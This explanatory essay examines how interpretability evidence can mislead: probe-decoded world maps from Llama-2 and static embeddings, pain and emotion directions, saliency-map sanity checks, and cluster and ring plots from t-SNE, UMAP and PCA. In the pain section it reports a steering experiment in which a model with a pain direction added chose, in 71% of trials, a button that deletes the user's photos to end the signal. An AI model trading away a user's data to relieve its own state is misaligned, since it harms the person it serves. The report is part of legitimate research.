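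Barenholtz found similar patterns on a world scale by checking which of 15,923 common words have GloVe vectors close to the names of places farther east, west, north or south. Eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", western places to "ucla" and "purdue", and southern places to "dengue", none of which is a coordinate. He picked these words because their correlations were extreme, so they illustrate the pattern but don't test it.

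The signal is also spread over many words. In the earlier version, removing the directions spanned by country names lowered GloVe's R² for latitude by 0.41. On the much larger set of released places, the same removal lowered R² by only 0.095, compared with 0.032 for matched random words.

Researchers knew that text contains geographical information well before the Llama-2 map; Louwerse and Zwaan published *Language Encodes Geographical Information* in 2009. Commenting on jacob_drori's post about the globe, gabrielrecc linked to that paper and suspected that very simple models would give similar results. De Sabbata and colleagues cite a finding by Godey and colleagues that coordinates are easier to decode from models whose training data contain more geographical information.

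Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out why a map should appear at all. They assume that the chance of two place names occurring together depends on how common each name is and on the distance between the places:

$$P_{ij} = P_i\,P_j\,C(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j)$$

Here *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that names *i* and *j* occur near each other, and *C* is a function that typically decreases with the distance between the places. Embedding models learn vectors whose dot products approximate how much more often than chance each pair of names occurs together.

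Three towns along a road are enough to see the effect. Let each town score 1 with itself, 0.5 with a neighbour and 0.25 with the town at the other end:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Principal component analysis of vectors with these dot products gives a first component proportional to (1, 0, −1). This component puts the towns in their order along the road, although the table contains no coordinates. With more towns, each further component is a wave that rises and falls more often along the road than the one before. A linear probe can approximate position by adding these waves together, starting with the slowest.

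For places on a plane, the number of components must quadruple to halve Karkada and colleagues' bound on the squared error. This helps explain why Gurnee and Tegmark could order places with a few dozen components but needed many more to position them. For the 48 contiguous US states, the slowly varying patterns that Karkada and colleagues predicted from distance alone agreed well with those in word embeddings and in a language model.

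This explanation doesn't settle whether a language model has a map. Another commenter on jacob_drori's post, gwern, pointed out that someone sure that word embeddings have no world model will conclude that the decoded map proves little about Llama-2, while someone impressed by the map may conclude that word embeddings contain more information about the world than people thought. Barenholtz partly accepts both views, calling the capacity of static embeddings remarkable but denying that decoding alone can distinguish a world model from associations in text.

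### A map from an untrained network

Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, went further and drew a map from an untrained network. They took Gurnee and Tegmark's places, kept those in the top ten countries in the FIFA football rankings, and passed data about each place through a small network with random weights. A ridge probe on the network's activations then put held-out places in recognisable positions on a world map.

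The obvious objection is that the coordinates were among the inputs. Altmeyer and colleagues blurred them first, by the formula

$$0.5 \times \text{coordinate} + 0.5 \times \text{noise}$$

where the noise has a mean of zero and a spread parameter of 5. Doubling the result gives back the coordinate plus the noise. If 5 is the standard deviation, the network received each location to within about five degrees, and if it is the variance, to within about two. They also added many random features, but a probe can learn to ignore those. Llama-2, by contrast, receives only a name, and anything it holds about the location has to come from training.

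Altmeyer and colleagues reply that Llama-2's training data very probably contained coordinates or features closely correlated with them. That is plausible, but their experiment illustrates how a probe can recover information already present in the input, so it doesn't provide a null figure for the Llama-2 map. A network with random weights that received only place names would provide a much better one.

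In a more useful experiment later in the same paper, Altmeyer and colleagues trained a probe to predict inflation from the activations of a language model fine-tuned on US Federal Reserve statements. They then tested it on sentences about rising and falling numbers of birds, including one about doves drifting into "dovelation territory". The probe predicted higher inflation for growing flocks and lower inflation for shrinking ones, so it was evidently responding partly to the wording. The effect was somewhat weaker than for sentences about prices. Barenholtz recommends a similar test for maps, using places whose described location conflicts with what their names and neighbouring words would suggest.

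### A globe from the same activations

jacob_drori's flat map and globe, both drawn from one Llama model, showed that the labels determine the shape of the picture. For some changes of shape, the ridge formula guarantees this, whatever the source of the vectors. If researchers multiply the table of targets *Y* by any matrix *M*, the best weights become

$$(A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top (YM) = \hat{W}M$$

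The predictions change in exactly the same way as the targets. A probe trained on a map that is twice as wide, upside down or sheared to one side will therefore produce that map, with the same transformation applied to its errors.

This formula doesn't guarantee a globe, because a globe isn't a linear transformation of a flat map. But each of the globe's three coordinates changes slowly across the Earth's surface, and Karkada and colleagues expect word statistics to supply slowly changing patterns. A globe made from GloVe would probably also look like a globe, but more blurred.

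Plotting choices can add to the effect. jacob_drori moved the predicted points outwards by a factor of 1.5 and said so in the caption. This makes the points easier to see, but readers can no longer judge by eye whether the probe put them at the right distance from the Earth's centre.

### What the language models add

Static vectors explain only part of the Llama-2 map. Llama-2-7B's median error is less than a third of the entry vectors', even though it has to identify each place from the name alone. Barenholtz also averaged the model's input embeddings over all the tokens of each name, which gave an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. The later layers raise both to 0.88. Combining a name's tokens can't explain most of that gain, so processing in context must add something, though much of what it adds is knowledge of which country the place is in.

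These comparisons also don't test whether the model uses what a probe can decode, because a GloVe vector doesn't produce any behaviour to change. Chen and colleagues did test this, but their interventions improved GPT-Neo's accuracy at naming a city's country by only 0.18 percentage points. Moving activations the wrong way reduced the accuracy to almost zero, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, since a large enough push in a harmful direction could disrupt an activation for many reasons.

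A more specific test gives better evidence. When Chen and colleagues moved the activation for Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, a classifier applied to the last layer gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower scores to Japan, China and South Korea. The scores didn't change enough to alter the classifier's answer, and regional features could produce the same pattern.

Averaged word vectors can't capture some spatial information because they ignore word order. For example, "The cup is left of the plate" and "the plate is left of the cup" have the same average. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on relations of this kind. The researchers added a vector for a direction, such as "right", to the model's activations and asked where an object was. The answer matched the added direction in 74.3% of cases. This is evidence that the model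 uses spatial relations in a described scene, although the experiment did not test for a map of the Earth.

### Directions for pain and emotion

Researchers have made similar claims about pain, a subject readers have more reason to care about. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) looks in 25 language models for a direction that represents pain. It averages the activations for sentences about painful situations and subtracts the average for control sentences, which cover fear, other negative emotions, bad events, harmless bodily sensations and neutral facts. It then displays the cosines between ten such directions as a grid. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and a cosine of 0 means they are perpendicular.

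In the grid, the main pain direction has a cosine of only +0.12 with fear, so the two look almost unrelated. But when Tagliabue and colleagues built both directions by subtracting the same neutral sentences, with the activations unchanged, the cosine rose to +0.58.

Suppose, for example, that activations have three perpendicular ingredients: distress, something specific to pain, and something specific to fear. Neutral sentences have none of them, pain sentences have one unit each of distress and the pain-specific ingredient, and fear sentences have one unit each of distress and the fear-specific ingredient. Measured from neutral, the pain and fear directions have a cosine of 0.5 because they share distress. If we instead subtract a control group that is half fear sentences and half neutral ones, the pain direction keeps half a unit of distress but gains minus half a unit of the fear-specific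 ingredient. These cancel in the comparison with the fear direction, so the cosine falls to 0.

Tagliabue and colleagues point out this dependence themselves. Barenholtz repeated the calculation on averaged static vectors for the same sentences and found the same pattern:

| Cosine of pain with fear | Original method | Neutral baseline for both | Control baseline for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (mean) | +0.12 | +0.58 | +0.08 |
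| GloVe | +0.05 | +0.61 | +0.11 |
| Word2Vec | +0.03 | +0.54 | +0.13 |
| fastText | −0.01 | +0.61 | +0.03 |

Static vectors also separate pain sentences from controls fairly well. With them, a randomly chosen pain sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen control 85% to 88% of the time, compared with 91% to 100% for the language models. They do much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences (66% to 71%), which all 25 language models do.

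Emotions are a similar case. *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), studies Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) reports that the researchers found representations of 171 emotion concepts. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) explains that, for each emotion, they averaged the activations on stories about it and subtracted the average for stories about the other emotions. The writer of the stories was told not to use the emotion's name or its synonyms.

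Despite that ban, the stories contain plenty of clues. In the example story for "desperate", a man has lost his job, his wife has left him, and he faces arrest. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't release their stories, so Barenholtz used a replication set covering 12 emotions. Averaged static vectors gave the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, against about 8% for random guessing. Accuracy was still 28% to 33% using the static vector for the emotion's name, with no training stories.

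Other results are harder to get from word associations. Tagliabue and colleagues compared conversations in which a user mistreats the model with conversations in which the user is suffering. The language models' pain direction responded 1.03 standard deviations more to the mistreatment. In four static embeddings, the difference ranged from −0.44 to +0.30. The researchers read the activations just before the model's reply, so they can't tell whether the direction represents the model's own pain or that of whoever speaks next.

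They also added the pain direction to a 72-billion-parameter model's activations and let it choose between two buttons. In 71% of trials, it chose the button that would end the added signal but delete the user's photos. It never chose that button when they added nothing. A random direction of the same size produced that choice in 33% of trials, so general disruption accounts for part of the effect. Removing the pain direction changed behaviour in only one of the 25 models. Tagliabue and colleagues caution that this is weak evidence against the direction's importance, because the models had expressed no distress to begin with.

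## Heat maps laid over photographs

Researchers who study image classifiers had learned to compare their figures with figures from an untrained network years before anyone drew a map from Llama-2. A saliency map scores each pixel in a photograph by how much it matters to the network's answer. Papers usually show it as a translucent colour overlay on the photograph. A photograph of a bird shows a bird whatever the network has learned, and some popular methods trace almost the same bird for a network with random weights. Colours over the bird therefore don't prove that the network recognised it by its head and wings, though they look like proof when the network answers "bird".

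### From a gradient to a glow

An image classifier takes in the brightness of every pixel and returns a score for each class, such as "bird" or "banana". The simplest saliency map is the gradient of one of these scores, *S*, with respect to the image *x*:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

The gradient at each pixel is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It is positive where brightening would raise the score and negative where it would lower it.

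Maps of raw gradients look noisy, so researchers developed variants that look clearer. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients is similar, but it averages the gradient over a series of images that runs from a baseline, usually black, to the photograph. Many networks contain ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. As guided backpropagation works back through the network, it also sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU.

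Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of small grids that respond to different patterns in the image. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids, and keeps only the positive values. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by the guided backpropagation map to add fine detail.

For several years researchers judged these heat-map methods mostly by eye. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) notes that the papers introducing them contained no quantitative evaluation. One of those papers explained that there was no ground truth to measure the maps against.

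Many authors take absolute values before turning the numbers into colours, so a pixel that counts against "bird" is coloured the same way as one that counts in favour. They also rescale each map to a fixed range, which makes a map of tiny gradients as bright as a map of large ones.

*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) describes the next step, clipping, with two limits, *p*₀ and *p*₁. Scores below *p*₀ get the bottom colour, scores above *p*₁ get the top colour, and a score *t* in between goes a fraction (*t* − *p*₀)/(*p*₁ − *p*₀) of the way up the scale. With limits of 0.2 and 0.5, a pixel that scores 0.4 gets the colour two-thirds of the way up the scale, and all pixels that score above 0.5 look equally hot.

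The smooth edges of many heat maps come from resizing. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, Grad-CAM on the common network ResNet-50 produces a grid of only 7 by 7 numbers. The software enlarges this grid 32 times in each direction and fills in the values in between, so a soft contour around an animal's head may be based on only three or four numbers.

Finally, authors choose the overlay's colours and transparency. The colours usually run from blue through green to red. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) points out that these colours can interfere with those of the photograph, and that the unimportant regions stay visible and can attract attention. The researchers therefore also tried blurring those regions instead of colouring the photograph.

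### An outline from arbitrary numbers

Multiplying by the input can make an object appear even if the gradient contains no trace of it. Take a tiny image *x* of a white zero on a black background, with white as 1 and black as 0, and a gradient *g* made of arbitrary numbers:

$$x = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&1&0\\1&0&0&1\\1&0&0&1\\0&1&1&0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad g = \begin{pmatrix} 4&-3&5&-7\\6&8&-2&-4\\-3&5&7&2\\-8&6&-3&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

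Multiplying them pixel by pixel and then taking absolute values gives

$$x \odot g = \begin{pmatrix} 0&-3&5&0\\6&0&0&-4\\-3&0&0&2\\0&6&-3&0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad |x \odot g| = \begin{pmatrix} 0&3&5&0\\6&0&0&4\\3&0&0&2\\0&6&3&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The zero is plainly visible. The four largest gradients (8, −8, 7 and −7) all fell on black pixels, so they have disappeared.

Now suppose a second network has a different arbitrary gradient, and its product with the same image is

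$$x \odot h = \begin{pmatrix} 0&4&3&0\\-5&0&0&-2\\6&0&0&5\\0&3&-4&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The correlation between the two products is about 0, as it should be for unrelated numbers. But the correlation between their absolute values is 0.76, because both are zero on the background and positive on the digit. Someone comparing the two heat maps would see the shape of the digit 0 in both.

Multiplying by the input has a weaker effect on ordinary photographs, because few of their pixels are exactly zero. But edges can appear in the map without it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows this for a very simple network that slides one 3×3 filter across the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the neighbouring positions where the ReLU is active. Across a uniform area, the same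 positions are active around every pixel, so the gradient stays constant. At an edge, the pattern of active positions changes, and so does the gradient. The edge therefore shows up in the map even when the filter's weights are random.

### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo and colleagues designed two tests to address this worry. In the weight-randomisation test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and redrew the saliency map, in effect making a null figure. They usually randomised the weights in stages, starting with the layers nearest the output. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network trained on the photo collection ImageNet. If a map depends on what the network learned, it should change a great deal.

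The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM barely changed, even after the researchers had randomised every layer.

For the label-randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the same kind of network on them. The network memorised the shuffled labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on its training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. For an image of a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. They point out that if a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

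"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the detector's output, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. The resemblance explains much of the maps' appeal. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for answering "bird", and viewers who expect the network to have looked at the bird will take the outline as confirmation.

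Integrated gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge. On a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape stayed visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network. Rank correlations between the absolute values of the maps before and after randomisation also remained high. But when the researchers kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The 4×4 grids above behave the same way. The signs depended on the trained weights, and taking absolute values had hidden the change.

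### The task and the score

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the outcome of the sanity check depends on the images. A good map for a network trained on handwritten digits should highlight the digit, but an untrained network may respond to the digit too, because nothing else is in the picture. The two maps would then look alike even if the method were perfectly faithful to both networks.

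So they designed tasks where a correct map for a trained network should differ from the map for an untrained one. In one task, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the item from the first of two groups, here the espresso. The trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while the untrained network's map covered both halves, with both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient. In another task, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and the guided backpropagation maps again differed clearly between the trained and untrained networks.

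These examples show that guided backpropagation isn't simply an edge detector. They are less helpful for interpreting the map of an ordinary photograph of a single bird, because that map may still look the same whatever the network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that a test both methods can pass may be too weak a basis for choosing between them.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) also reports problems with the scoring. The usual similarity score includes the covariance between matching patches of two maps, which is close to zero for unrelated noise. Because low similarity counts as a good result, a method that produced only random dots would do extremely well. The plain gradient is noisy, which may explain part of its success.

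They also compared the methods by covering the highest-scoring regions with a blurred copy and measuring how the network's output changed. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients on this test. They explained why some similarity should survive when researchers randomise only the top layers. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark before and after randomisation.

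How well a saliency method does on a sanity check also depends on the network's design. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tried four methods on three networks that locate objects in photographs. All four, including guided backpropagation, did well on one network, EfficientDet-D0. But guided backpropagation alters the gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the method gives the plain gradient.

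By 2026 the weight test had become a standard check, though researchers no longer treat a pass as proof that a map is right. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the established metrics. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests of Adebayo and colleagues necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the weight test only as a complementary check, citing the objections of Binder and colleagues. For SplitLRP, one of the methods it examines, the maps made before and after randomising the last three layers had a rank correlation of about 1.00.

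*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) acknowledges that the maps from its new method can look like the output of an edge detector. The researchers therefore randomised all the weights and redrew the maps for 100 photographs. The new maps had an average correlation of 0.28 with the originals, and the regions selected before and after shared an average of only 4% of their combined area. This is good evidence that the maps depend on the trained weights, but it can't show that they mark the right pixels, since maps of random noise would also have changed.

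The choice of similarity score can still reverse the result of a randomisation test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that its maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests a clear failure, but that the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps with only positive values. For example, four patches with scores of 10, 11, 12 and 13 have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the same scores in reverse order, even though the reversal makes the most important patch the least important.

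Much of the dispute has been about whether to accept or reject whole methods. For someone reading a single figure, it matters more whether the heat map over the photograph, in the colours used, would look different if the network were untrained. Adebayo and colleagues showed that it sometimes wouldn't, and none of the later objections changes that result.

### Whether the maps help people

A map can depend on the network and still not help the person looking at it. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that they sometimes improved people's performance, but commonly had no effect or even worsened it. The maps helped more often when people had to judge the AI, for example by predicting its answer, than when they classified the image with its help.

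In tasks about the AI, the maps mostly helped when its answer was wrong, perhaps because a highlight in an odd place can reveal an error. They mostly helped in tasks about the image when the AI was right, as one would expect if they simply made people more likely to accept its answers. Müller cites studies in which people uncritically accepted wrong answers. She also notes that the maps often raised trust without making people and AI perform better together.

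In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the heat map from that of the AI's diagnosis. They asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers whether X-rays of arms and hands showed a pathology such as a fracture. Participants judged each X-ray first on its own, then with a heat map over it, and finally after learning the AI's diagnosis and stated confidence. The study deliberately used a poor AI, which was correct on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

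| Accuracy of all participants | X-ray alone | After the heat map | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI correct | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Pathology present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |

The heat map made almost no difference overall, and all of the improvement came with the diagnosis. When there was a pathology, the map reduced accuracy from 65.9% to 57.6%, with students and qualified radiographers weighted equally, a statistically significant drop. One possible reason is that a highlighted patch on a wrist shows which area influenced the network's output but not whether the network detected a fracture there.

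Rainey and colleagues had no group that looked at the same X-rays twice without a heat map, so some of the drop may come from people second-guessing themselves. Many participants also used their phones, which are much worse than clinical screens for reading X-rays.

Participants' trust in the AI fell during the study, from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. That was sensible, since the AI was wrong on nine of 21 examinations. The drop shows that heat maps don't always raise trust, although participants had also seen the AI's diagnoses by then.

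*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages, first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing either a heat map or a written explanation. Accuracy rose after people saw the AI's answer and then levelled off, while confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. The explanation always came last, though, so a third look at the puzzle may also have made people more confident.

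*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Experts who received saliency maps alongside another kind of explanation were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75% for those without the maps, but the sample was too small to rule out chance (one-sided p = 0.09).

*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* studied people who judged photographs of faces for signs of genetic syndromes. They also seemed to use the highlighted regions sensibly. When the AI was wrong, their confidence fell by 0.154 with an explanation and by 0.056 without one. When it was right, their confidence rose by 0.409 with an explanation and by 0.296 without one. The standard errors were large, so this is only a hint that heat maps can help people notice mistakes.

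A bad map may be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that people given uninformative explanations as a control became worse at predicting a classifier's decisions. Yet researchers sometimes evaluate new maps by asking whether people like them. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether each map gave them enough information and whether it made them trust the model's classification. These ratings measure how persuasive a map is, and the output of an edge detector might also score well.

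### The same scores drawn differently

These experiments mostly compare showing a heat map with not showing one. To find out how the drawing affects readers, researchers have to keep the scores fixed and change only how they are drawn.

Zhao and colleagues showed Grad-CAM maps to three groups of 30 people, one group seeing them as plain masks, one as contour lines and one as heat maps. For each photograph, participants saw nine versions of the map with different thresholds or clipping limits and picked those that captured the object well. All three groups accepted more versions as the map's actual overlap with the object grew, but the increase was nearly twice as steep for heat maps and contours as for masks. When the overlap rose by half of its possible range, people accepted about four more of the nine heat maps, but only about two more of the nine masks.

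In one case, a participant accepted six heat maps of a polar bear, while another accepted only three masks made from the same scores. The first participant apparently ignored the dim areas around the bear and tolerated a dark gap at its waist. People also tended to prefer maps that covered too much of the photograph over maps that covered too little of the object. A generous lower clipping limit could therefore make a method look better without changing the network or its scores.

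This experiment measured whether the colours seemed to fit the object, not whether people understood the network. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) came closer to measuring understanding, though with text instead of photographs. Its 200 participants saw a simple program label restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Some saw how much each word mattered as a heat map over the text, others saw the same scores as a bar chart, and others saw no explanation. Everyone then predicted the program's decisions on new sentences and rated how predictable it seemed.

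People who saw heat maps found the program more predictable than people who saw bar charts did (p = 0.010), but the format had no significant effect on how well they predicted its decisions. Participants who trusted the program more also predicted its decisions less accurately, after Schuff and colleagues accounted for the other ratings and conditions. This correlation doesn't show that trust made them careless.

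Schuff and colleagues caution that they can't tell from their experiment whether the heat maps raised the ratings or the bar charts lowered them, so it doesn't establish that heat maps create a false sense of understanding. Their detailed comparisons suggest that the bar charts were responsible, because ratings for static bar charts also differed from ratings without any explanation, while they report no such difference for heat maps.

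## Clusters, circles and polytopes in two-dimensional plots

Many figures in interpretability papers show only dots on a white page, with no photograph or map behind them, so readers naturally attribute whatever shape the dots make to the model. Researchers have drawn particular attention to clusters, rings and polytopes, which are straight-edged shapes such as triangles and tetrahedra. Drawing any of these requires a projection, and part of the shape comes from that projection.

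### How t-SNE and UMAP place the points

Most cluster plots come from t-SNE or UMAP, two projection methods that aim to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the steps of t-SNE. For each point *i*, the software first divides a total of 1 among all the other points, with larger shares for nearer ones:

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k \neq i} w_{ik}}, \qquad w_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}$$

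Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between points *i* and *j* in the data. The width σᵢ depends on a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of close neighbours each point should have. If a point gave equal shares to 30 others and nothing to the rest, its perplexity would be exactly 30. The software adjusts each σᵢ until every point has the chosen perplexity, so points in crowded areas get a small width and points in sparse areas a large one. To get *P*ᵢⱼ, it then averages the share that *i* gives to *j* with the share that *j* gives to *i*, and scales the results so that they add up to 1 over all pairs.

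Next, the software puts the points on the page at positions *y* and computes a second set of shares from the distances there:

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

It then moves the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} P_{ij} \log \frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

Close neighbours have a large *P*, so separating them on the page makes the sum much larger. Distant points have a *P* near zero, so their own term stays tiny wherever they land.

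UMAP works similarly. It links each point to a chosen number of nearest neighbours, with stronger links to closer ones, then pulls linked points together in the plot and pushes other pairs apart. The number of neighbours has the same role as perplexity in t-SNE. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) cites a demonstration that varying one t-SNE setting produces a range of plots that includes UMAP's.

The formulas show why the size of a cluster means little. If one group is ten times as spread out as another, its points get a σ about ten times as large. The factor of ten cancels in the exponent, so both groups end up with the same shares and t-SNE draws them at about the same size.

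The gaps between clusters are unreliable for a different reason. With σ equal to 1, a point at distance 10 gets a share proportional to e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²², and a point at distance 50 gets one proportional to e⁻¹²⁵⁰. Both are effectively zero, so the shares hardly record which point is farther away.

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, demonstrated these effects on artificial data whose true arrangement they knew:

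| Data | What t-SNE drew |
|---|---|
| Two groups, one ten times as spread out as the other | Two groups of about the same size |
| Three groups of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another | About the right spacing at perplexity 50, equal spacing at lower settings |
| The same three groups with 200 points each | The wrong spacing at every setting they tried |
| 500 random points in 100 dimensions | Dramatic clusters at perplexity 2 |
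| A tight group in the middle of a group 50 times as wide | At perplexity 50, a ring of outer points around the tight group |

The random points are a null figure, and they show that a plot can have clumps when the data have none. The clumps depend on the perplexity setting, since the same points spread out evenly at perplexity 30. An author who tries several settings and publishes the plot with the clearest clusters could easily publish noise.

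### Same plot, different data

Bergam and colleagues proved that the strength of clusters can't be inferred from a t-SNE plot. Adding the same constant *C* to every squared distance in the data multiplies each term in the numerator and denominator of *P* by exp(−*C*/2σᵢ²). These factors cancel, so the plot doesn't change.

Suppose data points form two groups, with squared distances of 1 within a group and 9 between groups. Points in different groups are then three times as far apart as points in the same group. Adding 100 to each squared distance gives 101 and 109, so points in different groups are only about 4% farther apart, but t-SNE draws the same two clusters. Bergam and colleagues applied a version of this to a standard dataset of 2,638 cells and got an "impostor" dataset with much weaker clusters but a nearly indistinguishable plot.

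The trick preserves the order of the distances, so each cell in the impostor dataset keeps the same nearest neighbours. The plot is therefore no less reliable for seeing which cells are neighbours, but a reader who takes a wide gap to mean a large difference may be badly wrong.

Bergam and colleagues also took 200 points, all equally far from each other, and changed the squared distances by about 1%. Depending on the changes, t-SNE produced very different pictures. This matters for language models because distances between high-dimensional points are often nearly equal. The paper cites proofs that t-SNE does separate round clusters that are far enough apart in the data, but a cluster in a plot isn't necessarily one of these.

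### The argument over cell maps

Biologists have argued about these plots more than AI researchers have, because they use them constantly to sort cells by gene activity. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the data with its 30 nearest in the plot. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common, was consistently above 0.7. A distance of 0.7 means that about 14 of the 30 neighbours are the same.

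Some of this distortion is unavoidable because, on a flat page, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another. Chari and Pachter found more than two million groups of three to eight equidistant cells in one dataset. They also describe two methods for merging pancreas datasets that mixed the cells about equally well in the full data. In the UMAP plots, one method appeared to mix them well and the other hardly at all, so the plots would have led to the wrong choice.

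Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that Chari and Pachter used inadequate measures of quality. Their title refers to the charge that t-SNE and UMAP plots are as arbitrary as forcing the data into the shape of an elephant. They concede that these plots don't preserve distances, but find that the plots keep enough of the neighbourhoods and cell classes to be useful.

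Both sides can be right about the numbers. Sharing 14 of 30 neighbours is poor if the task is to find a cell's closest relatives. But in a dataset of 10,000 cells, random placement would preserve about 0.09 of the 30 on average, so even five shared neighbours would be far better than chance and could be enough to distinguish cell types.

### Plots of a language model's features

Interpretability researchers use the same plots for the features of language models. These features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is a feature, and researchers name it after the text that activates it. In one of these plots, the features for maths and code formed a group that the researchers called a "lobe", by analogy with brain scans.

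The analogy leads readers to see regions with borders, which t-SNE could produce on its own. The support for the claim comes from a separate measurement. The researchers found that features that tend to be active in the same texts also lie closer together than they would in a random arrangement. The measurement could have shown no such pattern, and its result doesn't depend on how wide the gaps look in the plot.

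Colour can also provide evidence in these plots. t-SNE doesn't use topic labels, so if authors colour the dots by topic afterwards and the colours form separate areas, the underlying data must contain something related to topic. The sizes of those areas and the distances between them remain uninformative. The axes are uninformative too, as *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) points out, because rotating a plot gives an equally valid result.

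Principal component analysis (PCA) projects data linearly onto a plane, so points that are close together in the data stay close in the plot, but separate groups can overlap. Even so, *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers widely use PCA to look for clusters. The best-known PCA plot in interpretability shows a ring.

### The ring of weekdays

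In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped sparse-autoencoder features that point in similar directions in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They then rebuilt the model's activations from one group at a time and applied PCA to the results. For one group, the dots for the seven days of the week formed a ring in calendar order. Another group gave a ring of months, and a third gave a curve of the years from 1900 to 1999.

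PCA ranks components by how much the points vary along them, and authors have to decide which two to draw. Engels and colleagues chose the two that showed the circle most clearly, usually the second and third. The first component measured how strongly the features were active, which appears in the plot as the radius of the ring. They therefore suggest that the whole shape is better described as a cone, and print the other components in an appendix.

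Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted representations of the weekdays and months from another model, Mistral 7B, in three dimensions. The rings seen in two dimensions are views from above of loops that also move up and down along the third component.

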